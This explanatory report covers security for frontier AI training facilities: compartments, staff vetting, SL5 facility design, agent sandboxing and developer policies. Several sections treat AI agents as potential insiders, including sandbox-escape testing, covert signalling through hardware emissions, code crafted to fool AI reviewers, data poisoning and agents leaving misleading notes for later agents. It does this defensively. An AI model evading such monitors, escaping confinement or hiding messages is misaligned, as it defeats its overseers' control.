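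Model weights are files that a developer can keep on a few servers, but a research insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and several people's memories at once, and each copy needs different protection. Outsiders can also infer some insights from how a finished model behaves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle. A compartment is a group of people, documents and systems that share one body of sensitive information, which no one outside the group may access. Their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Compartments first appear at ISL2.

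| Level | How the compartments work | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments have access lists and their own confidentiality agreements; software monitors information that moves between them | Noticeable; no personal devices or removable drives for research |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system separate compartments, even from privileged users | Large; strict travel rules, reporting of relationships, and remote work only from approved places |
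| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments, and each has separate suppliers | Severe; no remote work on protected insights, restricted travel and possibly living quarters on site |

At ISL5 these rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. The facilities and vetting can also take years to set up.

The rule against belonging to two top compartments may damage research the most, because new methods often combine existing ones. Ten such compartments create 45 pairs of subjects that no single researcher can study together. Compartments limit how much one person can leak, but they can't stop someone from leaking what they are allowed to know.

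The 20 experts in the study agreed that compartments were essential, but disagreed about whether protecting research insights justified measures that would greatly reduce productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strong security would reduce productivity and that it was needed against strong attackers. The study relies on expert judgement rather than measurements of research speed, so it doesn't settle the question.

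A developer can limit the damage by choosing what to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights lose their advantage within weeks, while others stay valuable for years. Strict compartments make more sense for the longer-lasting insights. A developer can also set a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

AI tools make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can search the entire codebase may reveal one team's methods to another. Training an assistant on internal documents creates a more lasting problem, because changing a document's permissions doesn't remove what the model learned from it. From ISL2 upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling which insights enter training data, and at ISL4 they would ban AI coding assistants that don't run locally.

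### Five tiers of staff

Access rules also depend on how much the developer can trust each person. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Tier | Access, vetting and monitoring | Main obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access; background disclosure, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
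| SenL-2 | More sensitive access; the same kinds of periodic checks | The same basic agreement |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive access and closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and their references | Accept two-person approval; report travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; same interviews and the most intensive monitoring | Special custodian rules and restrictions after leaving |

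All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. An attacker could still recruit an employee and carry out a theft within 13 months, so the system relies on monitoring between screenings.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but doubt that it is enough for SL5. A company can interview people and check lawfully available records, but it can't routinely search intelligence files for evidence that a foreign state has approached an applicant. Their draft suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

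The June update of *Personnel Screening*, a draft by the non-profit SL5 Task Force (2026), describes two paths. The first, a formal government partnership, would give the strongest assurance, but the government has to take part and might need new legal authority. The second, a set of private screening tiers, works without government participation, though shared government information would make it much better.

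The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* also covers how to screen people who aren't US citizens. This matters because AI developers hire internationally. Excluding all foreign staff would be simple, but developers would lose many researchers, and a foreign state could still recruit a US citizen.

No amount of vetting removes the need for technical controls. A company should estimate how much a custodian could steal if vetting failed, then reduce that amount with two-person approval and limits on outbound data.

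### AI agents as users

AI agents now write most of the code at some laboratories, so access rules designed only for people don't cover some of a cluster's busiest users. The SL5 draft and Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* both treat these agents as potential insiders.

An agent that uses a researcher's account gets all of that person's permissions, and the logs can't show whether the researcher or the agent acted. Each agent should therefore have its own identity, with temporary permissions for one task. An agent that tunes a network setting doesn't need to read the company's chat messages or open other teams' checkpoints.

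Agents also complicate two-person approval. If one agent writes a change and another copy of the same model approves it, both may miss the same problem. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code that attackers write to fool AI reviewers. At least one approver for sensitive actions should therefore be a person whose credentials no agent can use.

Human review can become a bottleneck. If agents produce 10,000 lines of code a day and a reviewer can check 300 lines an hour, the developer needs more than four full-time reviewers. The SL5 draft avoids some of this work by letting agents run research experiments in confined machines outside the weight enclaves. Only code that needs direct access to the weights has to go through signing. The model that writes the experiments can still run inside the enclave, because the code it writes can run elsewhere without the model's weights leaving.

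Developers don't always restrict agents as intended. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, the problems covered in Anthropic's August 2026 report include an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

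### An agent that tunes training runs

*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes training runs faster. The agent changes settings such as how a model is divided among GPUs, runs a short test, examines the result and tries again. Amazon uses the agent in production to tune the training of models for its advertising business.

In most of the paper's main comparisons, each tuning campaign ran in a fresh sandbox. The agent could read its instructions, the model's checkpoint and data, and the rules for valid changes, but could write only to its own campaign folder. It could reach the cluster only through a broker that accepted jobs for that campaign, checked each job's specification and logged every request.

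Separate software built each job by copying a working one and changing only the settings under test. It also enforced a budget of GPU-hours and refused changes known to alter what the model learns. This is an example of least privilege, because the agent could experiment freely within these limits but couldn't change them, including the list of forbidden changes.

Within these limits, the agent still raised training speed by 164% on the MiniMax-M2 model and by 34% on GLM-4.5. Fan and colleagues don't measure how much the broker slowed the agent down, but the campaign figures allow an estimate. A typical MiniMax-M2 campaign launched 13 jobs in 3.1 hours. A ten-second automatic check per job would add about two minutes, or 1%. If the agent had to wait half an hour for a person to approve each job, the campaign would take about three times as long.

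The results also show why a developer shouldn't rely on written instructions to restrict an agent. Amazon instructed the agent to retry a layout with memory-saving settings if it ran out of memory. On GLM-4.5, the agent did this for the most promising layout in only one of three campaigns, and that campaign found by far the fastest recipe. Fan and colleagues now want to move the most important search rules into software outside the agent, where the budget and correctness checks already are.

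In a test, the correctness checks caught all 29 faulty configurations and all five code faults that affected the model's first predictions, but missed all nine faults that affected only later learning, such as skipping part of the gradient exchange. Fan and colleagues consider this weakness less serious for their agent because the agent changes settings, not code. The weakness also matters for signed code. In a weight enclave, where researchers and agents submit new training code, a saboteur could get the same kind of fault past a short test.

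Agents can also affect later runs through the notes they leave. When Amazon's team checked the lessons from earlier campaigns, about a fifth were wrong, and one had steered a campaign away from the best layout. Agents can still propose lessons, but a person now reviews them before they enter the shared catalogue. A hostile agent could use an unreviewed catalogue to influence later agents, so write access to shared notes should get the same care as write access to code.

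### What the isolation audit can't show

Fan and colleagues audited 36 campaigns and found that the sandbox and broker blocked every request for anything beyond a campaign's own files and jobs. The training images included ten files with recipes for the test models, and no campaign opened any of them. This is good evidence that the controls worked during ordinary use.

The absence of escapes is much weaker evidence about an agent that is trying to escape. Eighteen of the campaigns used conventional search algorithms with no language model. Twelve used Amazon's agent, and six used another system based on language models. Even if the 18 language-model campaigns were independent and typical, zero escapes would be consistent with a true escape rate of up to 15% per campaign, at 95% confidence. That figure also applies only to agents with similar abilities and aims, and these agents could complete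 their task without breaking any rules.

The audit also depends on what the controls could observe. The broker checked job specifications, but an approved job ran on machines with fast RDMA links, where traffic can bypass the operating system. The agent could also run commands inside its own jobs, and the broker's log wouldn't necessarily show an attack launched from there against the network or a neighbouring machine.

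When Fan and colleagues tuned four of Nvidia's benchmark recipes, they ran a newer agent with web tools but without the sandbox or broker used in other experiments. They also don't mention a broker in their description of the production system, so the audit can't be taken as a test of Amazon's everyday use.

A stronger test would instruct capable agents to escape and reward them for succeeding. The testers could place harmless marker files in other projects, then use separate network and storage logs to check whether an agent had reached them. They would need to repeat the test when the agent, the broker or the job's permissions changed, because a safe result for one combination might not hold for another.

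## A training facility designed for security first

A developer could add most of the controls described so far one at a time, but an attacker can exploit the absence of any one of them. The SL5 Task Force's draft is the most developed public plan for combining them in a single facility. The Task Force has worked since March 2025 with engineers from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the latest update to 4 June 2026 and still numbers it version 0.1. The update's *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the March design.

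Thiergart and colleagues limited the draft's 43 controls to facilities, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. A finished facility would need many more controls, most of which the Task Force plans to take from existing government standards.

The draft bases the building on a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room or building where US officials handle sensitive intelligence, and adapts a subset of the SCIF rules. A developer that worries only about theft of weights and keys may need fewer of these rules than one that also wants to prevent sabotage, the escape of AI models and theft of research ideas. Soundproof walls, for example, do much more to protect a conversation about a new method than to protect terabytes of weights.

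### From the fence to the racks

A visitor would typically pass a perimeter fence, then the building's access controls, then a controlled area around the most sensitive rooms. These layers give guards several chances to notice an intruder before anyone reaches the equipment.

The sensitive rooms are called Red Zones, and any system with a network path to protected models or secrets must be in one. Systems in Black Zones have no such path, though both kinds of zone can be in the same building.

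Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier around a Red Zone, and pipes and ducts must not leave gaps in it. The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them, and those must stay shut and block radio signals and the view. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. Staff can't lock a running cluster in a container, so the 5-minute limit would presumably apply.

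Every entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so a person can't walk straight through. Visitors have to prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them.

Only staff in the top personnel tier, SenL-5, can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff one tier below and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit.

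This rule looks manageable in the computer hall. At the failure rate Meta reported, a job on 20,000 accelerators has a hardware failure about every two and a half hours. If a technician and two custodians spent an hour on each failure, that would take about 20 custodian-hours a day.

The rule is much harder to apply in an office. Under the draft, researchers can use the protected network from another city, such as San Francisco, but only from inside a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule would require every researcher there to have the clearance meant for custodians of the weights, or to have a custodian nearby all day. Clearing them all would undo the benefit of keeping the top tier small, so a later version probably needs a separate rule for Red Zones that contain no weights.

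### Electromagnetic leakage

Computers give off faint radio signals and disturb the current in their power lines, and both can vary with the data the computers process. TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against this kind of eavesdropping. In a Red Zone, this protection consists of radio shielding around the whole area and equipment that smooths the power supply so nobody can learn anything from its fluctuations. All equipment must use cables instead of wireless connections. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing.

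Systems that process protected models must also sit in a shielded rack that weakens signals from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues want this second layer partly because an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate in secret.

Shielding is useful mainly for protecting encryption keys and other short secrets. If a leak carried 1,000 bits per second, a trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight would take about 500 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

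Shielding a whole training cluster is a large job. At 72 accelerators per rack, a cluster of 20,000 fills about 280 racks, and each rack needs openings that let in power, cooling and network cables without letting signals out. The SL5 Task Force lists as an open question whether a weaker shielding specification would be enough.

### Which work goes where

Protected work takes place on an air-gapped research network, which can link several sites but has no connection to outside networks. The weight enclaves are isolated zones within this network.

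| Place | Work | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Anything that needs the internet, such as ordinary email | No network path to protected information |
| Staging area | Holding and screening outside data | Nothing moves on until it passes |
| Research network outside the enclaves | Writing code, running experiments, using lower-risk models | Unreviewed code may run on confined machines |
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning, running and examining protected models | Only tested and signed code |

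Experiments run outside the enclaves because research code changes too fast for full human review. When a protected model designs an experiment inside an enclave, only the code has to leave, and because it is text, it fits easily within the outbound limit. If the code is harmful, it runs on a machine that doesn't hold the protected weights.

This arrangement suits experiments on small or less capable models, but not experiments that need the protected model's weights, such as testing a new way to fine-tune it.

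Some experiments may start with a model below the developer's threshold for protection and end with one above it. The developer would have to predict this before the training run starts, or weights worth stealing could end up on a machine meant for unreviewed code.

The facility supports development, training and internal use but offers no public services, so a developer that wants to sell access to a protected model must run it elsewhere.

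The Task Force hasn't settled how far apart the zones have to be. An enclave might need its own racks, its own room or its own building. It is also unclear how to separate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones may share.

### Hardware on its way in

A tampered server can get past every layer of the building's security because staff bring it in themselves. The checks in the SL5 draft therefore begin before the developer buys anything. Under the draft, the developer keeps an inventory of suppliers, ranks them by how critical their products are and assesses them continuously. Its contracts require main suppliers to impose the same security rules on their subcontractors. Where possible, it buys from several suppliers, which is difficult for accelerators because few companies make them.

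Staff inspect critical parts when hardware arrives and periodically afterward, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also test a sample of the accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Testing a sample is good at finding a fault that every chip shares, but poor at finding a few altered chips. If staff test a random fraction *f* of the chips and an attacker has altered *k* of them, then:

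chance of testing at least one altered chip ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose staff test 500 of 20,000 accelerators, or 2.5%, chosen at random. If an attacker has altered 100 chips, the chance of testing at least one of them is 92%. If the attacker has altered only five, the chance is 12%, and staff would have to test about 7,400 chips to raise it to 90%. Even when staff test an altered chip, they may miss the change, because a well-made implant may behave normally until the attacker activates it.

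Tamper protection has to start with the chip's design and manufacture, since a backdoor added there could bypass every later control. Once the chip is in use, the protection has to cover the compute cores and the memory, where data is unencrypted. A chip that detects an attack might erase its secrets.

Private developers depend heavily on their chip suppliers for all this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but only companies with government contracts can use it.

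### Training data in quarantine

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like hardware, as a delivery that may contain an attack, such as poisoned text or code written to fool an AI reviewer. An attacker might also coordinate attacks on the facility's software and its training data.

All outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors there scan text, code, images, audio and video. Data that passes can move on. Anything that a detector flags or can't process goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample. Staff record which detector version checked each dataset, so they can rescan the dataset when a much better detector becomes available.

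People can read only a tiny part of a training set. If the detectors flag 0.1% of 15 trillion tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 375 working years to read the flagged text once. The draft sensibly allows reviewers to work from samples, but this means that only detectors check most of the data before it reaches the model.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They want developers to invest in research on detection, but are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

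This is a serious gap in a facility meant to withstand attacks by states, because training requires outside data. Staging still blocks known attacks, and a later scan may reveal that an old dataset was poisoned. By then the model may have learned from it, so the developer might have to return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain. The air gap and the outbound limit also restrict what a poisoned model can send out. The draft therefore protects the weights from theft better than it protects the model from sabotage.

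### RAND's secure inference data centre

A facility that only runs a finished model has no training data to poison. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes such a facility, also intended to reach SL5.

The design divides the facility into strict partitions and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. For example, prompts could arrive through one diode and answers could leave through another. Someone who sent a malicious prompt then couldn't open an ordinary two-way connection to the servers, although the answers could still carry hidden data.

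RAND also proposes formal verification for the protocols that carry data between partitions and for other components that need high assurance. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a precise specification. The proof covers only what the specification includes, so it wouldn't rule out a radio leak if the specification covered only the software.

According to RAND, developers can build such a facility today with proven technologies. This is plausible because the facility would have fixed software and few features, and engineers can verify small components that rarely change. But the facility as a whole remains unproven, and RAND recommends moving on to detailed design and prototypes.

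The same restrictions make the facility unsuitable for most services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, whose users may accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access in return for stronger protection.

### Why training is harder

Fixed software is the hardest of these restrictions to keep in a training facility, because researchers change training code every day and any change to a verified program may invalidate the proof. By contrast, an operator can verify a program that serves one model and then use it for months.

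A training facility also needs a steady supply of text, code, software packages and new reinforcement learning tasks from outside, while an inference facility needs little more than prompts once the weights are in place. Each delivery has to be screened, and screening can't yet stop a capable attacker.

Training a model can take far more accelerators than serving it to users. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, a dozen can hold a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight, with some room left for users' requests. A training run may need 20,000, which is more than a thousand times as many to inspect, shield and repair, all joined by networks that have to carry gradients at full speed.

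Researchers also need to see what is happening inside a training run, whereas the operator of an inference facility mainly needs to know that it works. To diagnose a run that is going wrong, researchers may need checkpoints, gradients or the model's internal values, and any of these can reveal secrets if it leaves the enclave.

Finally, the developer wants to use the model elsewhere, so the facility needs an approved way to move the weights out, which is also what a thief would try to do. Under the SL5 draft, the weights leave on encrypted physical media, so the people and machines that prepare those drives are among the most sensitive in the building.

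### Removing features or adding controls

RAND's *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) takes its approach from systems engineering. Its design exercise begins with the losses to prevent rather than a list of known attacks. Comer and Young listed the steps an AI data centre performs, then removed every step and feature it could do without. Finally, they defined the constraints that the remaining parts needed.

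The data centre would resemble a factory, with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical inputs and very few people on site. Its users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions.

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". Every unnecessary feature needs a control, and any control can fail. Leaving out a wireless card, for example, removes the need to monitor it. But this conclusion comes from a design exercise, and they don't report a test in which attackers tried to break into both a general-purpose facility with added controls and one designed for security first.

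The SL5 draft looks like the approach they criticise, because it is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues chose this catalogue because high-security organisations already use it and can easily see what SL5 adds.

The draft is more radical than its format suggests because some of its most important rules remove features, including outside network connections, wireless devices and interactive coding near the weights. An operator couldn't meet these rules by installing more security software in an ordinary data centre.

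In other respects the overlay supports Comer and Young's argument. The rules for the building had no direct equivalent in the NIST catalogue, so Thiergart and colleagues had to put them in a separate chapter. Ten of the 43 controls mainly refer the reader to NIST's general supply chain guidance.

Comer and Young's argument is convincing for inference, where an operator can remove most features and still have a useful service. It is weaker for training, because a facility with fixed software and no room for researchers to explore couldn't do much research. Even so, some parts of a training facility have one simple job and could be small, purpose-built and formally verified, namely the device that enforces the outbound limit, the service that checks signatures and the program that restarts a failed run. The research systems around them would still need ordinary controls.

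### OpenAI's list from 2024

Several of these ideas appeared in OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), published that May. OpenAI proposed six measures:

- trusted computing for accelerators
- guaranteed isolation of networks and tenants
- new physical and operational security for data centres
- audits designed for AI
- AI for cyber defence
- redundancy and continuing research, on the assumption that individual controls will fail

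The first measure has advanced the most. In 2024 OpenAI described confidential computing on GPUs as nascent. It wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached a GPU authorised to decrypt them. Nvidia now publishes a reference architecture in which models arrive encrypted and an attestation process checks the hardware and software. Anthropic has worked on a similar design for inference with the security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. Large training runs remain much harder to protect this way, as the earlier measurements of communication between accelerators suggest.

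OpenAI called "airgap" an "underspecified term" and preferred systems that could work offline when necessary. The criticism was fair, since the SL5 draft calls its weight enclaves air-gapped even though they accept code and requests from the surrounding research network. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI had put some related controls into its own research clusters, including private network links, limits on outbound traffic and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights. The Hugging Face incident two years later showed that isolation of this kind still had gaps.

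OpenAI's proposals for physical security included two-person rules and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. The SL5 draft has since turned the two-person rules into a detailed requirement. OpenAI also suggested exploring a remote "kill switch" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data. Wiping a training cluster's accelerators would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint, but wiping its storage as well could destroy the whole run. An attacker who could trigger the switch could then easily sabotage the run.

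A recent ranking suggests that much of OpenAI's programme remains unfinished more than two years later. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which work mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth, auditing protocols seventh and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, followed by formal verification of security properties. Some of the lead researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and so has an interest in the call for more auditing.

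### What can be added later

IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. The SL5 draft says that developers can't retrofit its long-lead items at short notice. The table sorts the main elements by how much of the facility a late change would disturb, though the order is partly a judgement.

| Element | Latest practical time | What makes it hard to change |
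|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation and other security features in accelerators | Before the chip's design is final | Nobody can add them to a finished chip |
| A site large enough for the whole training run | When choosing the site | Power and land may not be available later |
| Shielding, continuous walls and power conditioning | During construction | Refitting may require emptying the hall |
| Supplier checks and contract terms | Before purchase | Later inspection may miss tampering |
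| Shielded racks | Later, if the hall has room for them | Cooling and cables have to be redesigned |
| Vestibules and alarms | Later, with some building work | Existing entrances may be too small |
| Vetted staff | Later, but slowly | Screening and replacing people takes time |
| Encryptors and an outbound limit | Later, if few links cross the boundary | Engineers first have to find every link |
| Code signing, two-person approval and data screening | Later | Researchers have to change how they work |

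The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months. Either timeline would require a developer to build the shell and order suitable chips years in advance, then run the facility under looser rules until it needs the strict ones.

A facility that has run under looser rules may already be compromised on the day it switches to SL5. An attacker could have altered a server's firmware, recruited an administrator or copied the building's network plans. Before the switch, the developer would have to inspect the hardware again, reinstall firmware and software from trusted copies, replace the encryption keys and finish vetting the staff. These steps would not recover any weights that had already been stolen. If the developer can't spare the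 cluster for that long, it could keep part of the hall under strict rules from the beginning and expand from there.

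## How much security to build, and when

A facility built to the SL5 draft would go well beyond the security that leading AI developers have publicly promised. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both name SL4 as roughly the right level for AI that can automate AI research, but neither promises to reach it alone. OpenAI lists its main security measures without naming a RAND level.

### What the companies promise

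*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. A policy typically names a dangerous capability and the safeguards required for a model that has it. The table compares the security parts of three of these policies.

| Company | Security level | Capability that triggers it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
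| Anthropic | Its current protections (ASL-3) or better | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Chief executive and a designated safety officer decide; outside review in some cases |
| Anthropic | About SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Help with novel weapons of this kind, or automated AI research | The same |
| Google DeepMind | SL2+ | Severe misuse, for example in cyberattacks | Internal governance bodies |
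| Google DeepMind | SL3 | A substantial acceleration of AI progress | The same |
| Google DeepMind | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI | The same |
| OpenAI | A list of controls with no RAND level | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | An internal group advises, leaders decide and a board committee oversees; outside auditors check general security |

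Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most specific of the three. Its SL2+ is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a 24-hour response team. But the framework also allows weaker security if it at least matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used this rule, none would have to be the first to strengthen its security.

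Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with separate lists of what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

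Anthropic also narrowed a commitment shortly before it took effect. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, according to a version history it published (Anthropic, 2026). Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It counts the threshold as met if AI doubles the pace of progress, or if the company expects this to happen. Under its policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, AI-assisted monitoring of its own development work and published risk reports with outside review, but not to SL4.

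Outside reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, get a nearly complete version of the risk report and can publish their disagreements. Outside review is a stronger check than an internal committee, but the reviewers' job under the policy is to assess the company's reasoning, not to try to break into its clusters.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, sandboxes and restricted outbound traffic. The company supports its security programme with ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, which test how an organisation manages security in general. Auditors can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but that is little evidence that the procedures would stop an attack by a state.

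OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at release once a model reaches a Critical threshold. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified those safeguards. The gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was still putting stronger security requirements in place at the time.

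Google DeepMind and OpenAI also differ on how to secure models that can greatly assist cyberattacks. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+, because it expects better cyber defence to offset some of the harm from a theft. OpenAI now applies its strictest research security, partly because the models might attack the systems around them.

The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 were vaguer, though the companies may have changed them since. Meta promised to protect its riskiest models from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. Microsoft said it would strengthen security as a model's risk rose. xAI aimed to stop a motivated thief who didn't work for a state, a goal well short of SL5.

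### Standards and laws

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres is an analysis that will inform later guidelines, and the SL5 draft is still at version 0.1. Developers therefore have no finished public standard for a cluster that has to withstand attacks by a state.

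General security standards fill only part of the gap. FAI compared several of them, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's main catalogue of controls, with the needs of a site where one company owns everything and trains frontier models. It found many of the controls still useful, but identified several poor fits:

- The standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a site, while most of a training cluster's traffic stays inside.
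- They don't treat checkpoints as critical assets.
- They assume that buyers can put pressure on suppliers, but few companies make AI accelerators and the equipment around them.
- They rarely require protection against electromagnetic leakage outside classified sites.
- They have no common terms for incidents such as a poisoned training run or an altered checkpoint.

The last gap affects how quickly a team can respond. The usual advice is to disconnect a hacked server, but this can halt a synchronous job, so the team needs to agree beforehand which kinds of incident justify it. FAI recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay for AI training, much as the SL5 draft does.

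The laws in force mostly require developers to have a security plan and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither sets a RAND security level. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both laws without saying which attackers it expects to stop. According to GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' own frameworks, so it isn't surprising that the laws require little more.

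### The argument for starting SL5 now

The case for building security early has four premises. By about 2028, some AI models will be valuable enough for a leading state to make stealing them a top priority. The buildings, chips and vetted staff needed to resist such an attack take years to prepare. Developers can't add them quickly to a finished site. Preparing them costs little compared with the value of what they protect.

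Nevo presents much of the same argument but doesn't give the 2028 date. The essay recommends developing the tools for SL5 now, without necessarily using them all immediately, so that companies and the government would have the option of strict security later.

The date is plausible but uncertain. Anthropic says its systems might automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and in May 2026 it said powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. AI companies have an interest in making their products sound important, but Anthropic has also included its view of the pace of progress in a securities filing, where misleading investors carries legal risk.

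A state reserves its best operations for a handful of targets, and a powerful model won't necessarily be one of them. A state whose own developers are only a few months behind gains less from a theft, and it needs enough accelerators to use what it steals. Google DeepMind adds that faster research is likely to come from models built into a company's tools and working methods, which makes the weights alone less useful to a thief. This is one reason it recommends SL3 instead of something stricter.

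The objection is weaker once a model can do the research by itself. A few months' lead could then produce much larger gains, and a thief with enough computing power could use the model to build its successor. Google DeepMind therefore recommends SL4 at that point, even though this would probably hinder innovation.

The long construction time is a reason to start early, but a full training facility is still unlikely to be ready by 2028. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities, then full-scale construction. If these took six months, one year and two years, a programme starting in December 2026 would finish the pilots in mid-2028 and the full facility in mid-2030. Starting full-scale construction before the pilots finish would save time, but the builders would learn less from them.

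Early SL5 work also competes with more basic improvements for the same security engineers. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed its prototype of an isolated research environment so that staff could strengthen its existing systems, which it judged would do more for safety at that stage. This seems reasonable if ordinary criminals could still break into those systems. But specialists in chip design or shielding are less useful for such work, so a developer can start on hardware and buildings without taking many people away from urgent fixes.

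Some security controls are much **harder to add later** than others. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed its other workloads one by one. Software controls, unlike chips and shielding, can therefore improve within weeks, though this delays research.

Nevo suggests that pilot facilities could serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be critical only after training. This would reduce the need to predict which models will matter. A shelter wouldn't help if someone had already copied the weights during training, so it can replace a secure training site only for models that don't become attractive targets until after training.

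### What the published cost estimates cover

The fourth premise is the hardest to assess because published estimates are scarce and measure different things.

| Estimate | Source | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities | Nevo | No method given |
| About 20% extra computing for the inference under monitoring | OpenAI | The company's own estimate for its current system; varies widely between jobs |
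| A two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI | The company's account of what happened |
| High, medium or low burden on industry under four kinds of regulation | Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* | Judgement based on case studies, interviews and existing research |

OpenAI's 20% applies only to inference that the company monitors. If a developer uses half of its computing for such inference, monitoring adds about 10% to the total. The pause would equal 16% of a 90-day run, but the company could use some of the idle accelerators for other work.

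Anthropic planned a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines for its isolated research environment, but its October update gives no figures.

"Tens of billions" is large compared with the investment in one frontier model but small compared with the industry's planned spending. IAPS puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. A $30 billion facility would cost 100 times as much as a $300 million model. IAPS also reports that companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. At $300 billion a year, the facility would cost about 3% of three years' investment. The fourth premise therefore holds only if the facility protects many models, or if a theft would do far more damage than the loss of one model's training cost.

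### Building in stages

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a state will attack and would succeed against ordinary security, *r* the share of such attacks that SL5 would stop, *L* the loss from a theft and *K* the extra cost of the facility. Building is worthwhile if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *K*

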